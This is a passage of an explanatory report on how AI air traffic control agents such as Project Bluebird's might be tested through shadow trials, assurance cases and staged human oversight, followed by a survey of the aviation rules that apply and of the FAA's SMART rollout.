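No pilot hears the agent's clearances in either design. A real crew might refuse a climb because the aircraft is too heavy, ask the controller to repeat a level, or read back the wrong level. The twin can simulate some of these responses with or without live data. The agent also won't have to wait while two pilots talk over each other on the radio, unless researchers limit when it may send a clearance.

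The neighbouring controllers don't deal with the agent either. If it repeatedly sends aircraft into the next sector close together, the real controller there never receives them that way and so can't report a problem. Twenty acceptable handovers might together be too much for one person, but the trial would record only that each met the conditions agreed for it. Human controllers could work the neighbouring sectors inside the twin, but their traffic would then be simulated.

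Hidden running also can't show how controllers would come to rely on the agent. Procter and colleagues describe trust in a tool as volatile and say it depends on development, testing, training and people's experience with it. A controller might examine every proposal closely in the first week but, after thousands of good proposals, hardly examine any in the sixth month. The off-duty controller in another room could provide some early evidence, but knows that no aircraft depends on the answer.

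A longer trial would not remove these limits. It would improve the estimate of how often the agent makes unsafe proposals, but it would provide no direct evidence about the accident rate, because the agent would not be controlling real aircraft.

### A possible trial

This design is for a version of the agent that has already done well in replay, simulation and controllers' assessments. For the first two weeks, the data link runs without the agent while engineers check that working systems are unaffected and that the live data match the historical record.

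The main trial then runs for 400 hours in one sector, with 100 hours in each season. Both designs run at the same time, and the controllers on duty see neither one's output. If the sector holds ten aircraft on average, the trial covers 4,000 flight hours, which is very little compared with the accident target but much more than a three-run exam covers. At the rate in its last exam, Hawk would fail to ensure separation about 1,600 times during the trial.

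Researchers should fix the timetable in advance. Half of each season's hours could be in the busiest periods, a quarter in ordinary daytime traffic, and a quarter at night, at weekends and when the control centre splits or combines sectors. They should not postpone a session because of storms or a failed radar. Since this timetable has a larger share of busy hours than a normal year, researchers should report separate figures for each kind of traffic before calculating an overall rate.

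The developers must freeze both the agent and the twin during the trial, including any part of the twin that learns from live data. Keane and colleagues note that, according to European and American guidance, such real-time learning is incompatible with current certification processes. If a serious fault requires a change, the count of hours restarts from zero.

#### Reviewing disagreements

The agent and the controllers will disagree too often for people to examine every case. If the controllers issue 60 clearances an hour and the agent would have done something different in a fifth of those cases, there would be 4,800 disagreements in 400 hours. Three judges who each spent five minutes on every disagreement would need 1,200 hours in total.

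An automatic check can find the most worrying cases. Keane and colleagues describe a "technical safety" measure for the twin, which predicts the aircraft's paths with wide margins for uncertainty and tests whether the aircraft would stay separated without further clearances. The program should run this check on every clearance the agent proposes, and judges should review every failure. It should also run the check on the human controllers' clearances, because those of good controllers will sometimes fail too.

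The judges should then examine a random sample of 300 disagreements that passed the check. If they find no unsafe proposals, the 95% upper bound on the share of unsafe proposals among all such disagreements is about 1%. They should also examine 300 cases in which the agent and controller agreed, in case both made the same mistake. These 600 cases would take the three judges 150 hours in total. Wherever possible, the program should hide from the judges which clearance was the agent's.

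An outside group should analyse the results. For example, The National's *Flight path changes aim to cut planes' climate-warming contrails* (2026) reports that Imperial College London will independently assess Operation Blue Skies, another trial that NATS is taking part in. That trial will use AI forecasts to help aircraft avoid forming warming vapour trails over the North Atlantic. It will change the altitudes of real flights, so its organisers have kept it small. According to ATI, the changes will be minor, will go through standard air traffic control channels, and will take place on about 20 to 40 days each winter.

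#### Reportable events and stopping rules

The researchers and NATS should agree on the response to each kind of event before the trial starts:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Anything passes from the trial into the operations room, or the link slows a working system | Disconnect immediately, and restart only after an independent investigation |
| The data stop or become too old, and the agent carries on without a warning | Pause the trial until engineers find the cause |
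| Simulated aircraft lose separation | Save the log and have the judges review it within two working days |
| The agent ignores a conflict until after the latest time the judges consider safe | Review it in the same way, even if the aircraft stay apart |
| The agent's answer arrives after the next radar update | Count it, and investigate if this happens to more than 1% of answers in a day |

Testers also need to decide what to do if the agent detects a real danger that the controller has missed. If the agent's output is hidden during the trial, nobody may notice the detection until the next day. Someone watching live could phone the operations room, but a call about a false alert might distract the controller at a bad moment. The safest course is probably to leave live warnings to the alerting systems already in service and report anything serious afterwards through the normal safety process.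 Controllers should know about the trial in advance, and managers should not use it to grade them individually.

Nobody is in danger if a hidden agent performs badly, so the trial doesn't have to stop at the first unsafe clearance. Suppose the researchers would tolerate one confirmed unsafe clearance every 50 hours, or two per 100-hour block on average. They could stop the trial if any block has six or more. This rule would wrongly stop an agent that was exactly at the tolerable rate in about 1.7% of blocks, or 6.5% of full trials. An agent with ten times that rate would average about 20 unsafe clearances in the first block, and the rule would almost certainly stop it there. The trial shouldn't end early after a good start, since the remaining hours may include the first winter storm.

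### Bluebird's planned trial

Bluebird's original aim was more ambitious than shadow trials. sUAS News' *Project Bluebird* (2021) describes a vision of delivering the first AI system to control a section of airspace in live trials, working with human controllers. Silicon UK's later article, *UK Researchers Develop Train AI To Aid Air-Traffic Controllers*, gives the aim as running shadow trials before the project ended in 2026. Agents would work on real-time data so that researchers could compare their decisions with those of human controllers.

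When Karp and Iannotta wrote about the plan, NATS expected to have the hardware and software for the data link in place by Easter 2025. The team had not yet chosen an agent. In January 2026, Keane and colleagues wrote that the project had recently gained access to live operational data but was still developing the twin's ability to handle them. They said Bluebird was "aiming" for the world's first live shadow trial of a sector. Pepper and colleagues wrote the same month that the live feed already lets the twin reproduce current traffic. Both accounts may be right, because displaying live traffic is much easier than having an agent control a simulated sector alongside it.

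Two other events could be mistaken for the trial, but neither involved an agent working on live traffic. The "live trial" in CANSO's interview with Cannon was the real-time exam at the training college. NATS (2026) also announced that it had used the twin's technology in a "live recruitment process" in autumn 2025, when a platform called BLADE helped assess applicants for controller training.

No published evidence has been found that the shadow trial has taken place. NATS's project update of March 2026 doesn't mention one, and the controllers in the newer study by Procter and colleagues watched Hawk and Falcon in a simulated sector. NATS could have run the trial without announcing it, but for now there is no published record of hours, disagreements or failures from any Bluebird agent working on live traffic.

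## How would the results be combined, and who would accept them?

An assurance case could combine the results of the four tests, but at first it could support only a narrow use, such as suggesting clearances to a controller in one en route sector. Even that use would need evidence of how reliably the controller rejects bad suggestions, which none of the four tests provides. In Britain, NATS would have to accept the case first, then the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA). No binding British or European rule yet sets out what evidence is needed to approve a learned agent.

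### A case for advice in one sector

The top claim should be specific enough for someone to prove it wrong. One example is that, in this sector and within stated limits, aircraft are at no greater risk when controllers receive advice from version 3.2 of the agent than when the same controllers work without it. The claim specifies the version because the evidence is about that version. It compares working with and without the advice because advice can prevent some human mistakes as well as cause new ones.

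The limits restrict the claim to the conditions that the tests covered. In a hypothetical example, the program might give advice only when the sector holds 12 aircraft or fewer, the radar data are less than 12 seconds old, and there are no thunderstorms, closures or emergencies. Outside these limits the program stops giving advice, which is easy to arrange at this stage because the controller is still doing the whole job.

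Each kind of test then supports one sub-claim:

- Replay: in ordinary traffic, the agent doesn't propose clearances that competent controllers consider unsafe.
- Fast-time simulation: the agent keeps simulated aircraft apart across the traffic, winds and pilot behaviour expected within the limits.
- Adjudication: the agent's clearances ensure separation, and another controller could understand and take over its plan.
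- Shadow operation: the agent does as well on live data and answers in time.

*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* points out that assurance cases can be nested as modules, so the digital twin's own case could sit beneath the sub-claims that rely on simulated aircraft. Other evidence has to support the sub-claims that controllers catch enough of the agent's unsafe proposals and that the provider would notice if the agent got worse after launch.

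The table gives possible conditions for each stage. An asterisk marks a figure invented for this example.

| Stage | To start | To finish | Sent back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Developers have never seen the test days | 500 hours* of traffic with no confirmed unsafe proposal | The same fault appears twice* |
| Fast-time simulation | Simulated aircraft lose separation within 20%* as often as real ones in matched situations | At most one loss of separation per 10,000 flight hours*, at 95% confidence, in every kind of traffic | Any one kind of traffic exceeds the limit |
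| Adjudication | Developers freeze the agent | Satisfactory in every area of the exam, then 59 more runs* without a serious mistake | Judges confirm a serious mistake |
| Shadow operation | The data link has run cleanly for two weeks* | 400 hours* with no confirmed unsafe proposal, or longer if there are any; 99%* of answers within one radar update | Judges confirm six* unsafe proposals in any 100 hours |
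| Advice | At most one unsafe proposal per 1,000 flight hours*, and controllers miss at most one in 100* of them | Review after six months* | An unsafe proposal reaches an aircraft |

Only two of these conditions come from published work on Bluebird. The training college requires a satisfactory result in every area of its exam, and Keane and colleagues would ideally like an answer within one radar update. A provider would have to justify the other figures itself.

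An agent that fails should go back to the earliest test that ought to have caught the fault. Suppose it ignores a conflict during shadow operation because one aircraft's flight plan arrived late. Engineers should first add late flight plans to the replay and the simulation, and check that the old version now fails there too. If they only repair the agent, the early tests will miss the next fault of the same kind.

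The conditions also have to be acceptable in combination. If the AI makes one unsafe proposal per 1,000 flight hours and controllers miss one in 100 of these, they will issue one unsafe clearance every 100,000 flight hours. That is a tenth of the rate of lost separation assumed earlier for human controllers, so it would raise that rate by at most 10%. The AI's advice could prevent more losses of separation than it causes if it stopped some of the controllers' own mistakes, but only a test with controllers using the advice could show this.

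The 400-hour trial covers 4,000 flight hours, which is only just enough to show at 95% confidence that the agent met the limit if it makes no unsafe proposals. If it makes one, the trial would have to run for about 470 hours to show the same. Even an agent that made unsafe proposals at a tenth of the rate the limit allows would have a one-in-three chance of making at least one in the first 400 hours, so the provider should plan for an extension.

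### Faults that every test misses

Four tests look like strong protection if they miss different faults. If each misses 10% of faults, independently of the others, the share that escapes all four is

0.1⁴ = 0.0001, or one fault in 10,000.

But suppose 5% of faults are invisible to all four tests because the tests share data or a trajectory model. The share that escapes is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.05, or about one fault in 20.

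That is 500 times as many. A fifth test with the same blind spot would make almost no difference, but changing one of the existing tests so that it caught half of the hidden faults would halve the number that escape. Researchers wouldn't discover the problem by measuring each test separately, because a test that misses 10% of faults gets the same score whether or not the other tests miss the same ones.

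Bluebird uses the same digital twin to move the aircraft in closed-loop replay, in fast-time simulation and in the parallel simulation during shadow operation. The twin's models did not reproduce the Boeing 737-800s that start their descent slowly, so none of these tests would show an agent mishandling them. Comparing the agent's predictions with the live aircraft might reveal the problem.

The tests also rely on people from the same organisation. Its controllers described their techniques to Hawk's developers, and its instructors suggested the simulator's error limits and mark the agent. If they all overlook a hazard, it will probably be missing from the agent's rules, the simulated scenarios and the marking scheme. Finally, no real crew responds to the agent's clearances in any of the four tests.

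The assurance case should therefore list every model, dataset and group of people beside the sub-claims that depend on it. A provider could then add independent checks where they matter most, for example by having another team run part of the fast-time test with a different aircraft performance model, or by bringing in judges from another country's provider.

Researchers can also estimate the overlap by planting faults. They could make 200 copies of the agent, plant a different fault in each, and run every copy through replay, simulation and a short review by judges. If ten copies pass everything, all three tests missed 5% of the planted faults. The share of real faults they would miss is probably higher, because researchers can only plant faults that somebody has thought of.

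### How much should the earlier tests count?

By the time shadow operation starts, assessors already know something about the agent. Bayesian statistics can combine what an assessor believes with the new results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few assessors could defend such detailed beliefs. Software reliability researchers at City, University of London developed conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states one or two beliefs and the calculation uses the most pessimistic probabilities consistent with them.

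Suppose the provider needs to show that the agent makes at most one unsafe proposal per 1,000 flight hours. After the first three tests, an assessor is 90% confident that the rate is at most one per 10,000. The most pessimistic belief consistent with this assigns 90% probability to a rate of exactly one per 10,000, the highest rate in that range. It assigns the other 10% to a rate just above one per 1,000, because an unacceptable agent is hardest to detect when it only just fails the requirement.

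If the agent then runs for n flight hours without an unsafe proposal, the assessor's confidence that it meets the requirement is at least

0.9e^(−0.0001n) / [0.9e^(−0.0001n) + 0.1e^(−0.001n)].

The assessor's confidence would be 95.7% after 1,000 flight hours and 99.7% after 4,000, the length of the shadow trial. It would reach 95% after about 830 flight hours, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three, which doesn't take earlier tests into account.

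The number of flight hours that the first three tests save depends on how strong their evidence is. An assessor who started with 50% confidence would need about 3,300 flight hours, so the tests would have saved nothing. An assessor who thought there was a one-in-five chance that the tests shared a serious blind spot couldn't justify starting at 90%.

The assessor also has to believe that the agent is better than the requirement by some margin. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the rate of unsafe proposals is at most one per 1,000, and states no other belief about it. The most pessimistic belief consistent with this puts 90% on exactly that rate and 10% on a rate barely above it. The two rates are too close to tell apart in any trial, so the confidence stays at 90% however long the agent runs without an unsafe proposal.

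The method shortens the test for accidents, but not enough to make it practical. An assessor might start out 90% confident that an agent controlling real aircraft is ten times safer than the ESARR 4 target. That assessor would still need about 54 million flight hours without an accident to be 95% confident that the agent meets the target. Collecting those hours in the ten-aircraft sector would take about 600 years, compared with 2,200 years under the rule of three.

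### What a software change does to the evidence

The strictest rule restarts the count of failure-free hours after every change. That suits a shadow trial of a few hundred hours, but an agent in service would need updates for years. A provider that lost all its evidence with each update might put off correcting known faults.

A less strict approach is to add the doubts. Suppose the provider is 95% confident that the old version meets the requirement, and thinks there is at most a 10% chance that an update has introduced a serious new fault. The total doubt is at most 15%, so the provider can be at least 85% confident in the new version. To get back to 95%, it needs evidence about the new version.

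The chance of a new fault depends on how the agent works. Hawk follows written rules, so its developers can find the situations where a changed rule applies and have judges review every result that differs. This is harder with a learned agent. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a teaching case about an imaginary trial, describes a neural network with about 8,320 adjustable numbers. Retraining can change all of them, so the agent might get better at avoiding storms but worse at handling slow climbs.

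Rerunning all the replay and fast-time cases after retraining would take only computing time. Repeating adjudication and shadow operation takes far more effort, so developers will be tempted to skip them. They should repeat both after each retraining, at least until they have seen over several updates how often retraining causes problems that the replay and fast-time tests miss.

Evidence can also become outdated even if nobody changes the agent. If the provider redraws the sector or airlines introduce a new type of aircraft, the agent faces traffic that differs from its test traffic. A new screen layout could affect what share of the agent's unsafe proposals the controller catches.

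### Supervising, noticing and taking over

Once controllers can see the agent's advice, they also have to check it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* cites a well-documented risk that people who work with effective automation drift from active control into passive monitoring, even when the automation only advises. They then lose track of the traffic and are less able to step in. An explanation beside each proposal might keep them involved, but it takes time to read.

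In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) similarly writes that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that regulators ask whether people can realistically perform the role expected of them in normal and abnormal operations.

Testing the controller who checks the agent's proposals gets harder as the agent improves. If the agent made one unsafe proposal per 1,000 flight hours, it would make one every 100 hours in a sector with ten aircraft. A controller who spent 20 hours a week with the agent would see one about every five weeks. To show at 95% confidence that controllers miss no more than one in 100, they would have to catch about 300 planted errors in a row. Planting the errors at a realistic rate would take 30,000 hours of simulation. Planting one an hour would take 300 hours, but controllers who know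 that a bad proposal is coming every hour will check more carefully than they would at work.

The agent could help by reporting its uncertainty. The learned agent in the teaching case estimates its future reward, and a sudden fall in this estimate could trigger a warning. But the estimate measures only expected reward, so somebody would have to check how well a low value predicts danger. The estimate could also stay high if the agent's assessment of the situation was wrong.

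If the agent has control and the person only supervises, the person must also be able to take over in time. Suppose the agent clears BAW123 straight up through AEU666's level without turning either aircraft. The crew takes a minute to respond, the climb is slow, and the aircraft will lose separation four minutes after the clearance. A 30-degree turn moves AEU666 sideways at about 4 nautical miles a minute, so it takes 75 seconds to create 5 miles of separation. AEU666's crew needs another 15 seconds to act, and the controller needs 10 to speak and 30 to check where the other aircraft are and choose a turn.

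That leaves 110 seconds to notice the problem. BAW123 doesn't start climbing for the first 60, so the controller has 50 seconds, or about eight radar updates, to see that it is climbing too slowly. A controller who had cleared the climb would be watching for this, but a supervisor who had spent the last hour watching the agent get everything right might not be.

NASA studied this division of work with human controllers in the late 2000s. In simulations at its Ames Research Center, Thomas Prevot, Jeffrey Homola and colleagues compared controllers who resolved conflicts by hand with those who used software suggestions or left the resolutions to the software. They tested traffic at about the density of the time and at two and three times that density. Controllers working by hand struggled as traffic grew, but those with automatic resolution could supervise traffic they could not have managed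 alone. Conflicts that appeared with very little warning remained difficult.

These results support automated separation in normal conditions, but they also show the problem with using a person as the backup. If the software handles three times as many aircraft as a controller can, the controller cannot take over the whole sector when the software fails. The provider therefore needs a second automated system, a way to reduce traffic quickly, or a traffic limit low enough for one person to manage. Such a limit would give up most of the extra capacity the agent was supposed to provide.

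### From advice to supervised control

EASA sorts AI systems into four levels by what is left for the human to do. Level 0 systems gather and analyse information with no link to decisions. Level 1 systems assist a person. Level 2 systems make decisions or act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

The level depends on how people use an agent as well as on how it works. Keane and colleagues place Bluebird's agents between Levels 2 and 3, because the agents can choose and carry out actions that a person can override. If the same agent only advised a controller, it would be at Level 1 or on the border between Levels 1 and 2.

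A provider could increase an agent's authority in steps, each with its own test of the people involved:

1. The agent suggests a clearance, and the controller decides whether to say it to the pilot.
2. The controller approves the clearance with a click, and the system sends it by data link. This saves time, but clicking takes less thought than speaking, so researchers should check whether controllers catch fewer bad proposals.
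3. The agent sends a few simple clearances itself, such as instructions to change to the next sector's frequency, unless the controller cancels them within ten seconds.
4. The agent controls a quiet sector, with no more aircraft than the supervising controller could take over at once.
5. The provider raises the traffic limit a little at a time, and tests takeovers at each new level before using it.

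This sequence is illustrative, and a provider might reasonably stop at any step. Good results at one step are only partial evidence for the next. Thousands of hours of good advice would show that the agent's proposals were sound. But a controller would have filtered out any bad ones and chosen when to speak, whereas at step 4 nobody checks a clearance before it goes out.

The provider should also decide beforehand when to take authority away from the agent. For instance, if the radar data become too old at step 4, the agent might stop issuing new clearances and alert the supervisor. The supervisor will need time to take over, so this is safe only if the agent's earlier clearances ensured separation. Ensured separation, which the instructors insisted on, therefore becomes even more important as the agent gains authority.

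Someone other than the developers must have the power to stop the trial. The imaginary trial in the teaching case has a dedicated safety officer, observers from the CAA, and an oversight board that sets the conditions for starting and stopping it. According to the case, the board would have no precedent to follow, because nobody has tried a reinforcement-learning agent in live air traffic control.

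### Which rules bind

Some binding rules already apply to an AI adviser because they apply to any change in an air traffic system. European Regulation 2017/373 requires providers to produce a convincing safety assessment of such changes, and Britain has kept its own version. But these rules weren't written for software that learns, and they don't specify, for example, how representative the training data must be.

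The European Union's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, with its obligations taking effect in phases. It affects aviation through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation. EASA responded on 10 November 2025 with a proposal, NPA 2025-07, containing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), the specifications cover assurance, human factors and ethics, and apply to systems that learn from data. EASA says it aims for a framework that could later extend to more areas of aviation.

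A second proposal, planned for 2026, was to carry this framework into the rules for each area of aviation. It was not among the recent work that EASA listed in September 2026. EASA has said it may amend several regulations, including those on air traffic services, ground equipment and controller licensing. The licensing rules might need to change if supervising an agent became a job with its own training and exams.

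EASA's concept papers go into more technical detail. Issue 2, from March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2. Proposed Issue 03, released in June 2026 for ten weeks of consultation, adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, so it is the first version to cover both Bluebird's learned agent and rule-based agents like Hawk. The papers are guidance, but EASA says it already applies the first two issues to certification projects through special conditions, which bind the applicant in each project.

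EASA also thinks the evidence for a tool should be proportionate to how much people rely on it. If someone independently checks all of an AI tool's output, the tool may need no formal qualification. But if an approved organisation relies on unchecked output for a safety-related activity, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. A provider that used the digital twin's results to justify giving an agent authority would therefore probably have to qualify the twin as well.

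In Britain, the CAA recommends assurance cases for safety requirements and has published guidance on AI in aviation, CAP 2970. According to the teaching case, the guidance is incomplete and there is no established route for approving a reinforcement-learning adviser in live British airspace. A trial would first have to satisfy NATS's safety management system, and any advice would have to be consistent with CAP 493, the manual that governs how British controllers work. Liability is also unsettled. Keane and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the Law Commission, which reviews the law for the government, was still examining autonomous flight.

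The FAA's roadmap for assuring the safety of AI is also guidance. In the United States, unlike in Britain, the FAA both runs and regulates air traffic control, so it decides whether the evidence is good enough for a new tool that it wants to use.

Engineers may eventually have a common standard for machine learning. The standards bodies EUROCAE, in Europe, and SAE International, in the United States, are writing it together as ED-324 and ARP6983. Their committee slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target of June 2026. In the autumn of 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, due for publication by the end of the year. A separate report on the standard's gaps for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. A standard like this becomes binding only when a regulator or a contract requires it.

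| Document | Status in autumn 2026 | Does it bind a provider? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 2017/373 and the British version | In force | Yes |
| EU AI Act | In force, with phased obligations | In the EU, mainly through aviation rules |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | No |
| EASA concept papers | Guidance, with Issue 03 still a proposal | Only through special conditions |
| CAP 2970 | Guidance | No |
| FAA roadmap | Guidance | No |
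| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft | No |

A provider that wanted approval now would therefore have to agree with its regulator on much of the evidence case by case. EASA encourages early, non-binding technical discussions for this reason. These discussions would be a good opportunity to settle the figures marked with asterisks above, before anyone knows the results.

### SMART: a tool with a much smaller job

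The FAA launched SMART before the evidence for it was public. SMART plans traffic flows and does not separate aircraft. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes it as a planning layer that works alongside existing systems. FAA specialists review its recommendations and send them to a national command centre. The centre passes them to local facilities, where managers accept or decline them.

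A mistake by SMART should therefore cause a delay much more often than a danger, so SMART needs less evidence than an agent that chooses clearances. It still needs some, because a bad forecast could send too many aircraft into one sector at once and leave the controller there with more work than is safe.

SMART began operating around Washington on 21 September 2026. On 10 November, the FAA announced that it was extending the system to all 22 of its en route centres, according to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*. The agency credited SMART with 180 reroutes since the launch, saving an average of ten minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel per flight. The time savings total 30 hours, from fewer than four flights a day. AVweb did not report how the FAA calculated the savings or how many recommendations local managers declined.

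The agency says that people remain in charge. *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* (Davis, 2026) reports that officials also say phased testing, staff training and assessments came before the national expansion. In May, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford said that three competing companies had each built a digital twin of American airspace at "about a 96% confidence level", as quoted in CAPA's *US FAA Administrator* (2026). It is unclear from the quotation what the 96% measures. If it is the share of flights whose timing the twin predicts to within a few minutes, the twin would be useful for planning but far too imprecise for keeping aircraft 5 miles apart.

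Phillip Buckendorf, whose company Air Space Intelligence makes SMART, told KUNR that the machine "never makes a decision" and that much of the scepticism comes from people who haven't seen how it works. The airlines' trade association supports SMART. Dave Riley, a retired controller, called it a step in the right direction but doubted it would do much about the shortage of controllers. WWNO reported that he wasn't worried about it going rogue, because controllers would still keep the aircraft apart.

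Other critics object to how the FAA introduced SMART. The controllers' union says it had no part in testing the system. Don Beyer, whose congressional district includes Reagan National Airport, said he had learned that controllers were neither consulted on the design nor trained before the launch, according to Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'*. His account doesn't necessarily contradict that of the officials, who were talking about training before the later expansion.

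On 9 October, Beyer and 24 other lawmakers asked the FAA to pause SMART and answer questions, which Airways' *Lawmakers Urge FAA to Pause AI Air Traffic Management System* summarises. They asked whether officials had signed a safety risk document before the launch, whether the FAA had skipped or shortened any reviews, how it had validated the models, and how SMART performs in severe weather or with degraded data. They also asked whether a controller could override a recommendation after the facility's managers had accepted it.

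The FAA told the press that it was still testing the system and training staff. AVweb reports that the agency's November announcement didn't address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training. The lawmakers had also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation and the standard SMART had to meet before national use. The FAA announced the expansion 50 days after the launch.

The FAA may have tested SMART thoroughly without publishing the tests, and SMART's limited role makes a serious accident unlikely. But outsiders can't tell whether it met a standard set in advance. That gap would be much more serious for an agent that advised on separation, because the controllers who had to catch its mistakes would need to know where it tends to go wrong. Taking part in the tests would be one of the best ways for them to learn this.
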